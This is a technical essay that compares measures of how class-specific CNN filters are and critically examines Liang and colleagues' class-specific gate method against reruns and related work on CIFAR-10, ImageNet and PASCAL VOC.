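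The scale of this index is hard to interpret. Since $M$ can't exceed the number of classes, a filter with 100 top images can't score below 0.91 on CIFAR-10, even if it responds equally to everything. On ImageNet, 100 images from ten classes also give 0.91. The index also depends on the number of images. If the threshold is 90% and the images have equal weight, 100 images divided evenly among five classes give an index of 0.96, but five images from five classes give 0.

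A simpler measure is precision on top images, the share of a filter's most activating images that belong to one class. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2015 by asking people to label what had activated a unit in its top 60 images. If 50 of the 60 showed lamps, the precision was 0.83. Any unit above 0.75 counted as an object detector. Later researchers have replaced the human raters with the dataset's own class labels. This requires no new labeling, but it can penalize filters that respond to something broader than one class. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a filter that responds to any dog's face could have low precision for every class even though "dog face" describes it well.

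Both measures leave out nearly all of the data, since one hundred images are less than 0.01% of the ImageNet training set. An ImageNet class has roughly 1,200 images, so a filter's top 60 images are only about 5% of a class even if they all come from it. Precision can be perfect even when a filter misses most of a class, as with the filter that fires on only a tenth of the aeroplanes.

### Mutual information

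Suppose someone has to guess whether a photograph shows an aeroplane, and then learns the filter's pooled activation. Mutual information is the average reduction in their uncertainty. If $Y_c$ is 1 for images of class $c$ and 0 for all others, and $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, then

$$I(a_k; Y_c) = H(Y_c) - H(Y_c \mid a_k).$$

Liang and colleagues calculate this for every pair of a filter and a class and arrange the results in a matrix, $M_{kc}$. For each filter they take the highest value in its row, and they average these over all $K$ filters to get the mutual information score:

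$$MIS = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max_c M_{kc}.$$

They interpret a higher score as less filter-class entanglement. They estimate each value from samples because activations are continuous, using a function from the software library scikit-learn that gives results in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

Mutual information with the aeroplane label is suitably low, at 0.023 nats, for the filter that fires on a tenth of the aeroplanes. Because 900 aeroplanes produce no response, a missing response is only weak evidence that an image does not show an aeroplane. A filter that fires on every aeroplane and nothing else scores 0.325 nats.

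But a filter can be highly informative about a class without responding to it. A filter that activates for everything except aeroplanes identifies them perfectly by its inactivity, so it also reaches 0.325 nats, even though it responds to nine classes out of ten. Taking the maximum over the classes causes a further problem. If a filter's activation were exactly 1 for aeroplanes, 2 for ships, 3 for cats and so on, it would reveal the class of every image. The filter would get the highest possible value for all ten classes, and its maximum would be the same as that of a filter devoted to one class. A trained network is unlikely to contain such a filter, but the example shows that the MIS measures how well each filter distinguishes its best class from the rest, not how exclusively it responds to that class.

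Which of two networks is more class-related can depend on whether one measures class selectivity or mutual information. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, and found that batch normalisation lowered the filters' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class. They concluded that it discourages filters with information concentrated on one class and encourages filters with information about several.

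### The ceiling, and the ImageNet score

Learning an activation can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with, so $I(a_k; Y_c)$ is at most $H(Y_c)$. If a fraction $p$ of the images belong to the class,

$$H(Y_c) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

When the classes are balanced, $p = 1/C$, so the ceiling is about 0.325 nats for 10 classes and about 0.008 nats for 1,000. It falls because an image is less likely to belong to any given class when there are more classes, which leaves less uncertainty for the filter to remove. The ceiling applies to every entry in the matrix, and therefore to the MIS.

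Here are the scores that Liang and colleagues report for networks trained with their gate and for networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Classes | Ceiling | MIS with gate | MIS without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.325 | 0.1603 | 0.1119 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.6259 | 0.5514 |

The CIFAR-10 scores are plausible, at 49% and 34% of the ceiling. A filter that fires on every aeroplane, every ship and nothing else has a mutual information of 0.186 nats with either class. Even with the gate, the average filter has less mutual information than that with its best class.

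If the sample is balanced, the ImageNet scores are impossible under the definition given. The higher score is about 79 times the maximum possible score. Using bits instead of nats doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the maximum in bits is still 0.011.

Unbalanced sampling could raise the ceiling, but an average of 0.6259 would require at least one class to make up about 32% of the sample and the filters to identify it almost perfectly. The ceiling would also rise, to $\ln 2$ (0.693) for every class, if each class was compared with an equal number of images from other classes. Liang and colleagues describe neither procedure and write only that they sample images and labels "across the dataset". Because ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, this sampling does not explain the scores.

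The explanation may lie in the target variable. The formula for the matrix uses the yes/no label, but elsewhere the paper describes the measure as the mutual information between a filter's activation and the network's prediction for each class. If the target was the network's continuous score for the class, the ceiling would not apply. If it was the full label with 1,000 possible values, the ceiling would be $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. Neither fits the formula, and the continuous score also doesn't fit the scikit-learn function that Liang and colleagues name, which takes a categorical target. The README in their code repository covers experiments on VOC Part, a different dataset, so it doesn't settle the question.

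The gate still raises the ImageNet score by 14%, which might indicate more class-specific filters if both networks' scores were calculated the same way. But the calculation is unknown, so only the CIFAR-10 scores are usable as evidence.

### Correlation with a yes/no label

The ordinary correlation coefficient between a filter's activation and the label $Y_c$ is

$$r = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

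where $\mu_c$ is the filter's mean activation on the class, $\mu_{\neg c}$ is its mean on all other images, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activation over the whole dataset. The numerator is the same difference that appears in the class selectivity index. Here, though, it is divided by the spread of the activations, so a class mean that comes from a few very strong responses counts for less. The filter that fires on a tenth of the aeroplanes has a correlation of only 0.30.

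Correlation also separates one-class filters from two-class filters on large datasets. A filter that fires equally on every image of two classes and on nothing else has a correlation of 0.67 with either class when there are 10 classes, and 0.71 when there are 1,000. A perfect one-class filter has a correlation of 1 in both cases. Unlike mutual information, correlation has a sign, so a filter that fires on everything except aeroplanes has a correlation of −1 with the aeroplane label.

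Correlation shrinks when the class is rare, unless the filter is perfect. Suppose a filter's mean for its class is three standard deviations above its mean for other images, with the same spread inside each group. The correlation is 0.67 with 10 balanced classes but 0.09 with 1,000, although the filter separates its class from the others equally well in both cases. A low correlation on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a filter separates its class poorly.

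The next table applies all five measures to five invented filters, using 10 classes of 1,000 images each. Ties among the top images are split evenly between the classes, and the threshold for the top-image index is above 50%. Mutual information and correlation are each given for the class where they are highest.

| The filter's activation | Selectivity index | Top-image index (100 images) | Precision (60 images) | Mutual information | Correlation |
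|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on aeroplanes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.325 | 1 |
| 1 on aeroplanes and ships, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.186 | 0.67 |
| 10 on a tenth of aeroplanes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.30 |
| 0 on aeroplanes, otherwise 1 | 0.06 | at least 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.325 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 on aeroplanes, otherwise 0.8 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.325 | 1 |

Every measure gives its maximum to at least one filter besides the first. The last filter is the hardest to judge because it identifies aeroplanes perfectly, and a linear layer could use the difference of 0.1, but it is active on every image and so would also appear in a list of active filters for a cat. Only the selectivity index is low because of this. The index can't distinguish the first filter from the third, but mutual information and correlation both can, so combining the index with either of them singles out the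 first filter.

### Comparing the measures on a real network

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, tested several measures on the same units in AlexNet, an influential early image classifier from 2012. They ran about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of 233 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer, conv5. In the two fully connected layers that follow, which have 4,096 units each, they recorded 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. They also recorded most of the units in the output layer, fc8, which has one unit per ImageNet class.

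One study compared four measures. Two were the class selectivity index, which the study calls CCMAS, and precision, calculated from the class labels of the 100 images that activate a unit most. The strictest was localist selectivity, which a unit has only if every image of one class activates it more than any image of any other class. The fourth, top-class selectivity, was new and is a graded version of localist selectivity. It is the share of a class's images that come before the first image from another class when all images are ranked by activation.

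No unit in the three hidden layers was localist, and the average scores on the other measures were far apart.

| Layer | Top-class selectivity | Precision | Selectivity index, best class | Selectivity index, second-best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | below 0.25% | 9.6% | 0.491 | 0.464 |
| fc6 | below 0.25% | 12.1% | 0.844 | 0.821 |
| fc7 | below 0.25% | 15.4% | 0.848 | 0.831 |

For the last column, Gale and colleagues recalculated the index with the second-highest class mean in place of the highest. The two values are nearly equal, though the second should be much lower if a high index meant that a unit was devoted to one class. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%. With 1,000 classes, an index of 0.848 means that a class's mean is about 12 times the average of the others, and 0.831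 means about 11 times. Many classes can be that far above the average at once if the unit is silent for most of the rest.

A unit's top images can nearly all belong to one class even though the unit responds weakly or not at all to some other images of that class. The unit with the highest precision in fc6 had 95 Monarch butterflies among its top 100 images and a selectivity index of about 0.92. But its most common response to a Monarch was zero, which occurred for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs (5.8%). Its mean activation on Monarchs was 39, compared with a maximum of 95. Gale and colleagues showed example photographs at zero, the mean and the maximum, and all are recognisably Monarchs.

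A year later, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) added measures from signal detection, which count hits and false alarms at a threshold. Of the 60 images that activated the unit most strongly, 59 were Monarchs, but a threshold that let only those 60 through missed 95% of the class. Another measure, informedness, is the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The unit's best informedness was 0.82, which is high, but roughly 99% of the images above the threshold that achieved it were not Monarchs. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

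The false-alarm figure is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, because Monarchs make up only one in 580 of the photographs. A unit that responded to 90% of Monarchs and 1% of everything else would be an impressive detector by most standards, yet about 87% of the images above its threshold would be false alarms. Whether the Monarch unit is a poor detector depends partly on whether one expects a single unit to identify a class on its own.

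Top-class selectivity can make a selective unit look unselective, which is the opposite of the selectivity index's fault. Each unit in fc8 exists to score one class, yet the average top-class selectivity there was only about 5%. The fc8 unit for goldfinches scored 8.4%, although almost all the goldfinch photographs activated it more than most other images did. A single unusual photograph from another class can be enough to make the score low. So although the tiny values in the hidden layers rule out localist units, they don't show that hidden units carry little information about class. Gale and colleagues accept this criticism of their measure and call for better ones.

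Their evidence comes mostly from AlexNet, which was not trained to encourage class-specific units. The 2020 follow-up also examined a few units in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, including the three that an earlier method had rated the best bus detectors. Gale and colleagues found that none of the three reached a precision of 0.75. Neither study tested filters like those of Liang and colleagues, which might do much better on hits and false alarms.

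In their 2019 study, Gale and colleagues also compared the class with the highest selectivity index for each unit with what people saw in images made for that unit. They used a second network to generate 100 images that strongly activated each unit, and asked 333 people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 59.3% of the fc8 units, but for only 4.3% of the conv5 filters and 3.1% of the fc6 units. Among the units that met this 80% threshold, the object people named matched the class with the highest selectivity index 94.6% of the time in fc8, 18.9% in fc6 and never in conv5, where only 11 of the 256 filters met the threshold. For one of those 11, everyone saw dogs and the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor".

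## How does a class-specific gate tie filters to classes, and what did its tests show?

Liang and colleagues presented their method at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. The network runs without the gate matrix at test time, so any tie between filters and classes must be in the network's own weights.

### From one class per filter to a looser rule

When a training image of class $y$ passes through the gate, row $y$ of the gate matrix multiplies the filters' feature maps, one entry per filter. This has the same effect as multiplying the pooled activations, so the score of class $c$ becomes

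$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, G_{y,k} \, a_k.$$

The gate has little effect on a network whose filters already match it, but a large effect on one whose filters don't. The aeroplane photograph from the first section had pooled activations of 1.6, 0.8, 0 and 0.1. If the aeroplane row of the gate is (1, 1, 0, 0), the gate removes only the 0.1 from filter 4, which raises the aeroplane score from 3.9 to 4.0 and the ship score from −1.7 to −1.6. But if an image produced the ordinary network's average responses to aeroplanes, which were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the same gate would remove 1.1 of a total activation of 2.7.

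In the ideal case of one class per filter, every column of the gate matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Liang and colleagues relaxed this for two reasons. Similar classes share features, and a matrix of only zeros and ones is hard to learn, because gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, changes numbers in small steps and can't do so if no values between 0 and 1 are allowed. In the relaxed version, an entry can take any value from 0 to 1, as long as each column still contains a 1. A filter for wheels could then be fully open for cars and trucks, or fully open for cars and half open for trucks.

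### The loss

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda_1 \, \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde{y}^G) + \lambda_2 \, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g).$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The first term is the usual loss for a classifier, where $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction without the gate. The second is the same loss for $\tilde{y}^G$, the prediction with the gate. It is high when the gate blocks filters that the network needs for the image's class. The third term is the sparsity penalty, which is zero while the entries of the gate matrix sum to at most the chosen limit $g$, and grows as the sum rises above $g$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms.

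Both predictions come from the same filters and the same linear layer. Without the third term, the gate could stay fully open for every class, and the second term would then repeat the first. Each column must contain a 1 because otherwise all the entries could shrink together while the activations grew to compensate, and the gate would look sparse without blocking anything.

### The algorithm

The three terms are not all minimised at once. Training alternates between epochs (passes through the training images) with and without the gate.

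1. In an epoch without the gate, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the first term.
2. In an epoch with the gate, it adjusts both the weights and the gate matrix to reduce the second and third terms.
3. After each change to the gate matrix, the algorithm divides every column by its largest entry in absolute value, which brings the largest entry back to 1.
4. It then clips the entries, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

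Suppose a filter's column for aeroplanes, ships and cats is (1, 0.6, 0.1), and a gradient step changes it to (1.05, 0.42, −0.03). Dividing by 1.05 gives (1, 0.4, −0.03), and clipping the negative value to 0 gives (1, 0.4, 0). The gate still passes the filter's full response for aeroplanes, but only 40% of it for ships and none for cats.

Whenever a gradient step pushes the largest entry in a column above 1, the division in step 3 also shrinks all the other entries in that column. If each gradient step pushed the largest entry only 0.1% above 1 and nothing else acted on the other entries, they would fall to 37% of their original size after 1,000 steps. This may explain why the ImageNet gate ended up so sparse. Its entries summed to only about 820, far below the limit $g$ of about 51,200 at which the penalty stops working. Liang and colleagues attribute such low values to this rescaling step.

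Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, give a different training schedule for each dataset. They train ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 120, using the gate in one of every three epochs. For the six PASCAL VOC animals, they start with a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet. They train it for ten epochs without the gate, then use the gate in two of every three epochs, up to a total of 150 epochs.

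The gate can't be used at test time, because choosing a row requires knowing the correct class, which the network is supposed to predict.

### A shortcut through the gate

The dependence on the correct class also creates a problem during training, which *PICNN* (2023), a paper proposing a rival way to train class-specific filters, calls label leakage. In the simplest form of its method, the correct label determines which filters an image can use, as in Liang and colleagues' gate. The loss for that part of the training quickly fell to zero because the network could predict the label from which filters were open, without needing to learn anything about the image.

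For example, suppose ten classes have six filters each, every filter has an activation of 1 on every image, and each filter has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest. With the gate in place, a photograph of an aeroplane scores 6 for "aeroplane" and 0 for every other class, which gives the correct class a probability of 98%. The second term of the loss is then only 0.02, even though the activations don't depend on the image.

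This solution fails in the epochs without the gate. With all the filters open, every class gets a score of 6, so the network can only guess. If the weights stay as they are, the network can classify aeroplanes correctly only when the six aeroplane filters have a higher total activation on aeroplanes than any other class's six. The second term ties the weights to the gate, and the first term then makes the activations follow the weights.

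However, this pressure acts only on a group's total response, so one excellent aeroplane filter could make up for five that respond to everything. It also requires only that the right group responds more than the others. Cross-entropy still falls as the gap widens, which favours weaker responses to other classes, but no term in the loss penalises those responses directly.

In their appendix, Liang and colleagues attribute the effect to the network having to produce similar outputs with and without the gate. If the gate blocks a filter for aeroplanes, that filter should respond to them as little as possible, because its response would be present in one case and missing in the other. This reasonably explains the tendency, but the loss doesn't compare the two outputs. It only penalises each output for giving the correct class a low probability, so measurements are needed to show whether the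 filters became class-specific.

### Accuracy, and a rerun by another group

ResNet-20 reached 91.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the gate and 91.69% with ordinary training. The difference of 23 out of 10,000 test images is too small to interpret without repeated runs. The gated network also had a higher mutual information score (MIS).

On ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.76% to 67.84%, a loss of 1.92 points, or 960 extra errors on the standard validation set of 50,000 photographs. Liang and colleagues describe their networks' accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary networks or even slightly better, which is somewhat too favorable for the ImageNet result. They apply the same description to ResNet-152 on the PASCAL VOC animals.

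Liang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 and write that the results consistently support their conclusions. They present ResNet-20 because its last convolutional layer has only 64 filters, which are easier to plot. In a table about attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks, they give accuracies of 88.85% with the gate and 88.03% without. These differ by three to four points from the accuracies they report elsewhere in the paper for what they describe as the same networks. They don't explain this discrepancy, which is much larger than the difference between training with and without the gate.

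*PICNN* reruns the gate method using ResNet-18 on three datasets: CIFAR-10, six animal classes from PASCAL VOC Part, and STL-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in ten classes. It measures accuracy with all the filters, without the filters assigned to the class in question, and with only those filters. The ordinary networks have no assigned filters, so *PICNN* assigns their filters to classes at random.

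| Dataset | Training | All filters | Without the class's filters | Only the class's filters | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 95.0% | 58.8% | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gate | 83.0% | 65.9% | 50.5% | 0.132 |
| PASCAL VOC Part | Ordinary | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.9% | 0.203 |
| PASCAL VOC Part | Gate | 78.1% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 0.148 |
| STL-10 | Ordinary | 89.5% | 89.4% | 77.8% | 0.148 |
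| STL-10 | Gate | 88.8% | 69.9% | 37.3% | 0.115 |

The results contradict Liang and colleagues. The gate reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points, and it lowered the MIS on all three datasets instead of raising it.

The CIFAR-10 accuracy may reflect the rerun more than the method. The default settings listed in *PICNN* differ a good deal from those of Liang and colleagues. The networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, have 128 filters in the relevant layer for CIFAR-10, and use a different optimiser with a much lower learning rate. The method might have trained badly under these conditions, and researchers have little reason to tune a competing method as carefully as their own. But poor training is a less convincing explanation for the results on the other two datasets, where the gated networks were within a point of ordinary networks' accuracy and still had a lower MIS. At the least,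 the increase in MIS that Liang and colleagues report seems to depend on the set-up.

### Do the filters follow the gate?

Liang and colleagues first compare the gate matrix with the matrix of mutual information between filters and classes, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The mutual information matrix is sparser for the gated network than for the ordinary one, and its strongest elements almost coincide with those of the gate matrix. Liang and colleagues show this overlap in a figure but don't quantify it.

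This comparison is informative because the activations come from the network without its gate. The shortcut in the previous example would have failed it, since filters that respond identically to everything have no mutual information with any class. But training was meant to produce this match, so the match shows only that training worked for this network. It doesn't show that the filters are exclusive to their classes, since a filter can have high mutual information with a class by being inactive on it. It also doesn't show whether anyone understands the network better.

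A second comparison does take the direction of the response into account. Liang and colleagues measure how closely the row of the class-filter table for class $y$, written $a_y$, lines up with each row of the gate matrix:

$$S_{y,c} = \cos(a_y, G_c).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if no filter is non-zero in both. Suppose the invented gate has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) for aeroplanes, (0, 1, 1, 0) for ships and (0, 0, 0, 1) for cats. The sparse network's aeroplane row has cosines of 0.98, 0.38 and 0.06 with these rows, in that order, and the ordinary network's has 0.82, 0.61 and 0.43. The aeroplane gate gives the highest cosine for both networks, so the important difference is how far that cosine exceeds the other two.

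Liang and colleagues make this calculation separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. For the correctly classified images, each class aligns mainly with its own row of the gate. For the misclassified images, it often doesn't, and similar classes, such as cars and trucks or ships and planes, have high cosines with each other's rows. The researchers conclude that misclassification probably happens because shared filters extract features common to both classes, and that this proves "to some extent" that differentiating the filters helps accuracy.

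The first half of this is plausible. If an image of a truck activates the car filters and the network calls it a car, then the active filters at least match the answer, as premise 3 of the argument in the first section requires. The second half doesn't follow, because ordinary networks also confuse cars with trucks. This analysis doesn't include an ordinary network, since one has no gate to compare with. The only direct evidence on accuracy is the difference of 23 images. Splitting the images by outcome also affects what the averages can show. An accuracy of 92% leaves about 800 errors on the test set, or roughly 80 per class, and each of these images was put in the error group because the network responded to it unusually.

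The clustering of pooled activations described earlier supports the same conclusion, but only for the network with the hand-fixed gate. The scale in the plots runs to about 10 for the gated network and about 2.5 for the ordinary one, a change that sparsity measures would miss, so a threshold for "active" filters that suits one network would not suit the other.

### Removing the aeroplane filters

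Ablation tests more directly whether the filters matter for the decision. Liang and colleagues removed every filter with a gate value above 0.5 for aeroplanes from the gated ResNet-20, then computed a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network assigns images of each class to every other class. The network could no longer recognise aeroplanes. For comparison, they removed the 10% of filters (about six) with the highest average activation on aeroplanes from the ordinary network, which still recognised them. Removing the filters for two classes at once gave a similar result.

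They conclude that a class's filters are indispensable for recognising it. This is the paper's best evidence for premise 3, because it comes from intervening in the network rather than from describing its activations again. The training doesn't guarantee this result. In the gated epochs, the network learns to recognise aeroplanes using only the aeroplane filters, but it is never tested on whether it can recognise them without those filters.

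The comparison with the ordinary network is not entirely fair, because Liang and colleagues chose the gated network's filters by their assignment to the class but the ordinary network's filters by their activation. A highly active filter may do little to separate one class from another. In the invented table for the ordinary network, filter 1 has the highest mean activation on aeroplanes (0.9), but it responds almost as strongly to ships (0.8), so removing it might lower both scores by similar amounts and leave the predicted class unchanged. A better comparison would remove the filters that do most to raise the aeroplane score above the others. An ordinary network might also fail that test. The number of filters removed is less of a concern, because the gate's L1-density of 0.1000 means that each class has an average of 6.4 open gates, so the two groups were probably of similar size.

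*PICNN* reruns the test on all the classes. Removing the assigned filters lowered the gated network's accuracy by 17 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on PASCAL VOC Part and 19 on STL-10, while the ordinary networks lost at most 0.2 points. So the assigned filters matter far more than a random group does, even in a rerun that was otherwise unfavourable to the method.

But the gated network still classified 65.9% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly without the filters assigned to their class. If those filters were indispensable, the figure should be close to zero. With only the assigned filters, accuracy on STL-10 fell from 88.8% to 37.3%, so most of the images needed filters assigned to other classes. An explanation that listed only the aeroplane filters would leave out much of what the network used. It is unclear how far this applies to Liang and colleagues' own networks, because they show confusion matrices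 for one class and one pair of classes, and don't report how well the assigned filters work alone at test time.

### Correlation between filters

The phrase "highly class-related representation" is based mainly on different evidence, about the filters' weights. For these experiments, Liang and colleagues again used ResNet-20 with the hand-fixed gate, which gives each class six private filters. They also trained an AlexNet with 25 private filters per class and six shared ones.

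Liang and colleagues treated each filter's weights as one long list of numbers and calculated the cosine between every pair of filters. The cosines formed blocks in the gated networks but showed no clear pattern in the ordinary ones. Within the gated networks, filters for the same class had similar weights, while the cosine between filters for different classes was near zero. The share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.1 was also lower than in the ordinary networks, which they interpret as less redundancy among the filters.

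Liang and colleagues then picked the filters that each class activated most strongly, six per class for ResNet-20, and averaged the cosines between filters in different classes' groups. With ten classes, that gives 3,240 pairs, counting each pair in both directions. The average was about half as large in the gated networks as in the ordinary ones, for both ResNet-20 and AlexNet. They infer that different classes tend to activate uncorrelated filters, so the classes' representations overlap less.

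This average depends on both how similar the weights of distinct filters are and how many filters the classes share. The same filter can be among the six most active for two classes, and its cosine with itself is 1. If two classes share three of their six filters, those three alone add 3/36, or 0.083, to their average. Private filters remove much of this overlap, so the average would fall even if the weights of distinct filters were as similar as before. Less overlap is a gain if one wants class-related activations, but counting the shared filters would measure it more directly.

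Filters can also have nearly orthogonal weights without those weights having anything to do with class. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-20 has 576 weights, covering 3 × 3 positions across 64 feature maps. If two such filters had random weights with a mean of zero, their cosine similarity would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, and fewer than one pair in a hundred would reach 0.1.

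In their appendix, Liang and colleagues give a reason to expect a connection. They argue that a filter that should not respond to aeroplanes will have weights roughly orthogonal to the features that aeroplanes produce in the previous layer, while an aeroplane filter will have weights that lie among those features. But because of ReLU, a filter will also be inactive for aeroplanes if its weights point away from their features. Inactivity is the property that matters for interpretation, and orthogonal weights are one way to produce it.

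Fixing the gate by hand makes the blocks easier to see, but it also means the researchers chose the filter groups before training started. Filters 1 to 6 became aeroplane filters because the gate assigned them to that class from the first gated epoch. The experiment shows that training can impose such an arrangement on a network for ten classes, but not that filters sort themselves this neatly when the gate is learned, or when 1,000 classes have to share 512 filters.

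### Finding the animal in the picture

In their last test of interpretability, object localisation, Liang and colleagues checked whether a filter responds to the part of the image that contains the object. They used ResNet-152 and PASCAL VOC photographs of birds, cats, dogs, cows, horses and sheep. They cropped each photograph around an animal and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels, which gave 3,644 training images and 1,700 test images. The photographs come with outlines of the animals, which they did not use in training.

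Liang and colleagues compare three ways of marking a region. A gradient map shows which pixels most affect a filter's pooled activation. An activation map is the filter's own feature map, enlarged to the image's size and cut off at a threshold. A class activation map combines all the feature maps using the class's weights (see the first section). They score each region by its overlap with the animal's outline, calculated as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. They also report the share of images in which this overlap reaches 20% for gradient maps or 30% for the other two.

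The gated network did better for nearly every animal. These are the results for cats.

| Map | Average overlap, ordinary | Average overlap, gate | Images that reach the threshold, ordinary | Images that reach the threshold, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, one filter | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% | 80% |
| Activation map, one filter | 0.38 | 0.47 | 70% | 86% |
| Class activation map, all filters | 0.37 | 0.40 | 78% | 84% |

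Unlike the gate comparisons, this test uses information that was not available during training. The loss does not include the animals' locations, so the method did not directly optimise localisation. The gain is largest for the activation maps of single filters, as one would expect if each filter had become less responsive to other things.

The scoring method weakens the result because it doesn't check whether a filter localises the class the gate assigned to it. It matches each filter to the animal that the filter localises best in the test images, so a filter assigned to dogs could count as a successful cat filter. The close crops used as test images also make the absolute scores hard to judge. If a cat fills half of its crop, marking the entire crop gives an overlap of 0.5, higher than any average in the table.

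The two networks may not have had the same training either. In the appendix published with the conference paper, Liang and colleagues state that they retrained only the gate, the linear layer and the last two blocks of the network. In another version, they state that they froze the first three of the network's four main stages for gated training, but only the first two for ordinary training. The learning rate was also a hundred times higher in the gated epochs than in the others. Some of the difference in localisation could come from these choices.

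*PICNN* includes a similar comparison on PASCAL VOC Part, using Grad-CAM, a variant of class activation maps that takes its weights from gradients. The maps show what the network highlights with all its filters, only those assigned to the class, or only the remaining ones. If the gate had separated the filters by class, the assigned filters should highlight the animal, and the others should highlight something else. The maps for the assigned and remaining filters showed no significant difference in either the gated network or the ordinary one. The maps were judged by eye, by researchers promoting their own method. But the comparison is relevant to the gap in the original test because it uses the filters that the gate actually assigned to each class.

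The paper also applies the method to detecting images altered to fool a network. Liang and colleagues report no experiment with human participants, so their claim of "better interpretability" is based entirely on properties of the network.

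## What other training methods produce sparse or class-specific filters?

Methods for training sparse or class-specific filters differ mainly in how they assign filters to classes. Researchers can fix the assignment before training or let the network learn it. Liang and colleagues did both, first with a gate set by hand and then with a learned gate. Other methods leave classes out of the loss and restrict only how many filters are active or whether activations can be negative.

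### Early methods

According to *PICNN*, Jiang and colleagues used a fixed assignment of hidden-layer filters to classes in their 2017 label-consistent networks, so that the labels could supervise the hidden layers directly. They did this to improve classification. In a deep network, the training signal from the output can fade before it reaches the earlier layers, and direct supervision avoids this.

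Zhang, Wu and Zhu's interpretable CNN (2018) trains each filter in a late layer to respond to one part of an object, such as an animal's eyes, to make the network easier to understand. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the filters class-specific. *PICNN* calls the training class-agnostic, while Padalkar, Lee and colleagues list the method among the class-specific ones in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*. A filter would be class-specific if it detected only cats' eyes, but not if it detected any animal's eyes.

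*PICNN* provides some indirect evidence through its results for a 2021 successor by Shen and colleagues, which extends the idea from ball-shaped regions to regions of any shape. The successor's mutual information score (MIS) on CIFAR-10 was 0.067, compared with 0.191 for an ordinary network, and its score was also lower on the other two datasets. A filter can therefore have a clear meaning without providing much information about the class.

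### Letting training choose the filters

Elite BackProp, by Kasioumis and colleagues, assigns filters to classes according to how often each filter activates for each class. Padalkar and colleagues explain that its loss penalises filters that are unlikely to activate for a class and reinforces those that are likely to. A small early difference between filters can therefore grow until only a few "elite" filters respond to the class. The researcher chooses how many elite filters each class should have, but not which ones. Kasioumis and colleagues report very sparse activations with no loss of accuracy. Training also determines each filter's class under Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity penalty.

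The weights of the final layer can also assign filters to classes, since they show how much each filter matters for each class. *Learning Class Regularized Features for Action Recognition* (Stergiou, Poppe and Veltkamp, 2020) uses these weights to adjust the hidden layers of networks that classify videos. At each chosen layer, the method predicts the class, then strengthens the feature maps with high weights for that class and weakens the others. Because it uses a prediction instead of the label, it also works at test time. Accuracy on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions, rose from 65.3% to 67.7% for a 101-layer ResNet. The method has no sparsity term, and Stergiou and colleagues don't measure whether the filters respond to fewer classes.

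The method in *PICNN* is closer to the gate. It learns a table of probabilities with one row per class and one column per filter. For each training image, it switches every filter on or off at random, using the probabilities in one row. The same final classifier then makes two predictions, $\hat{y}$ from all the filters and $\tilde{y}$ from only those that are on, and training minimises

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde{y}),$$

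with $\lambda = 2$ by default. No term penalises the number of filters that are on. Switching a filter off lowers the loss only if the filter was raising the scores of the wrong classes relative to the right one.

Gradient descent can't adjust a probability through a random switch, because the switch jumps between 0 and 1. *PICNN* therefore writes the state of the switch as $z = p + \eta$, where $p$ is the probability that the switch is on and $\eta$ is the difference between $z$ and $p$. If $p$ is 0.7 and the switch is on ($z = 1$), $\eta$ is 0.3. Training treats $\eta$ as a constant, so it can adjust $p$ using the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$.

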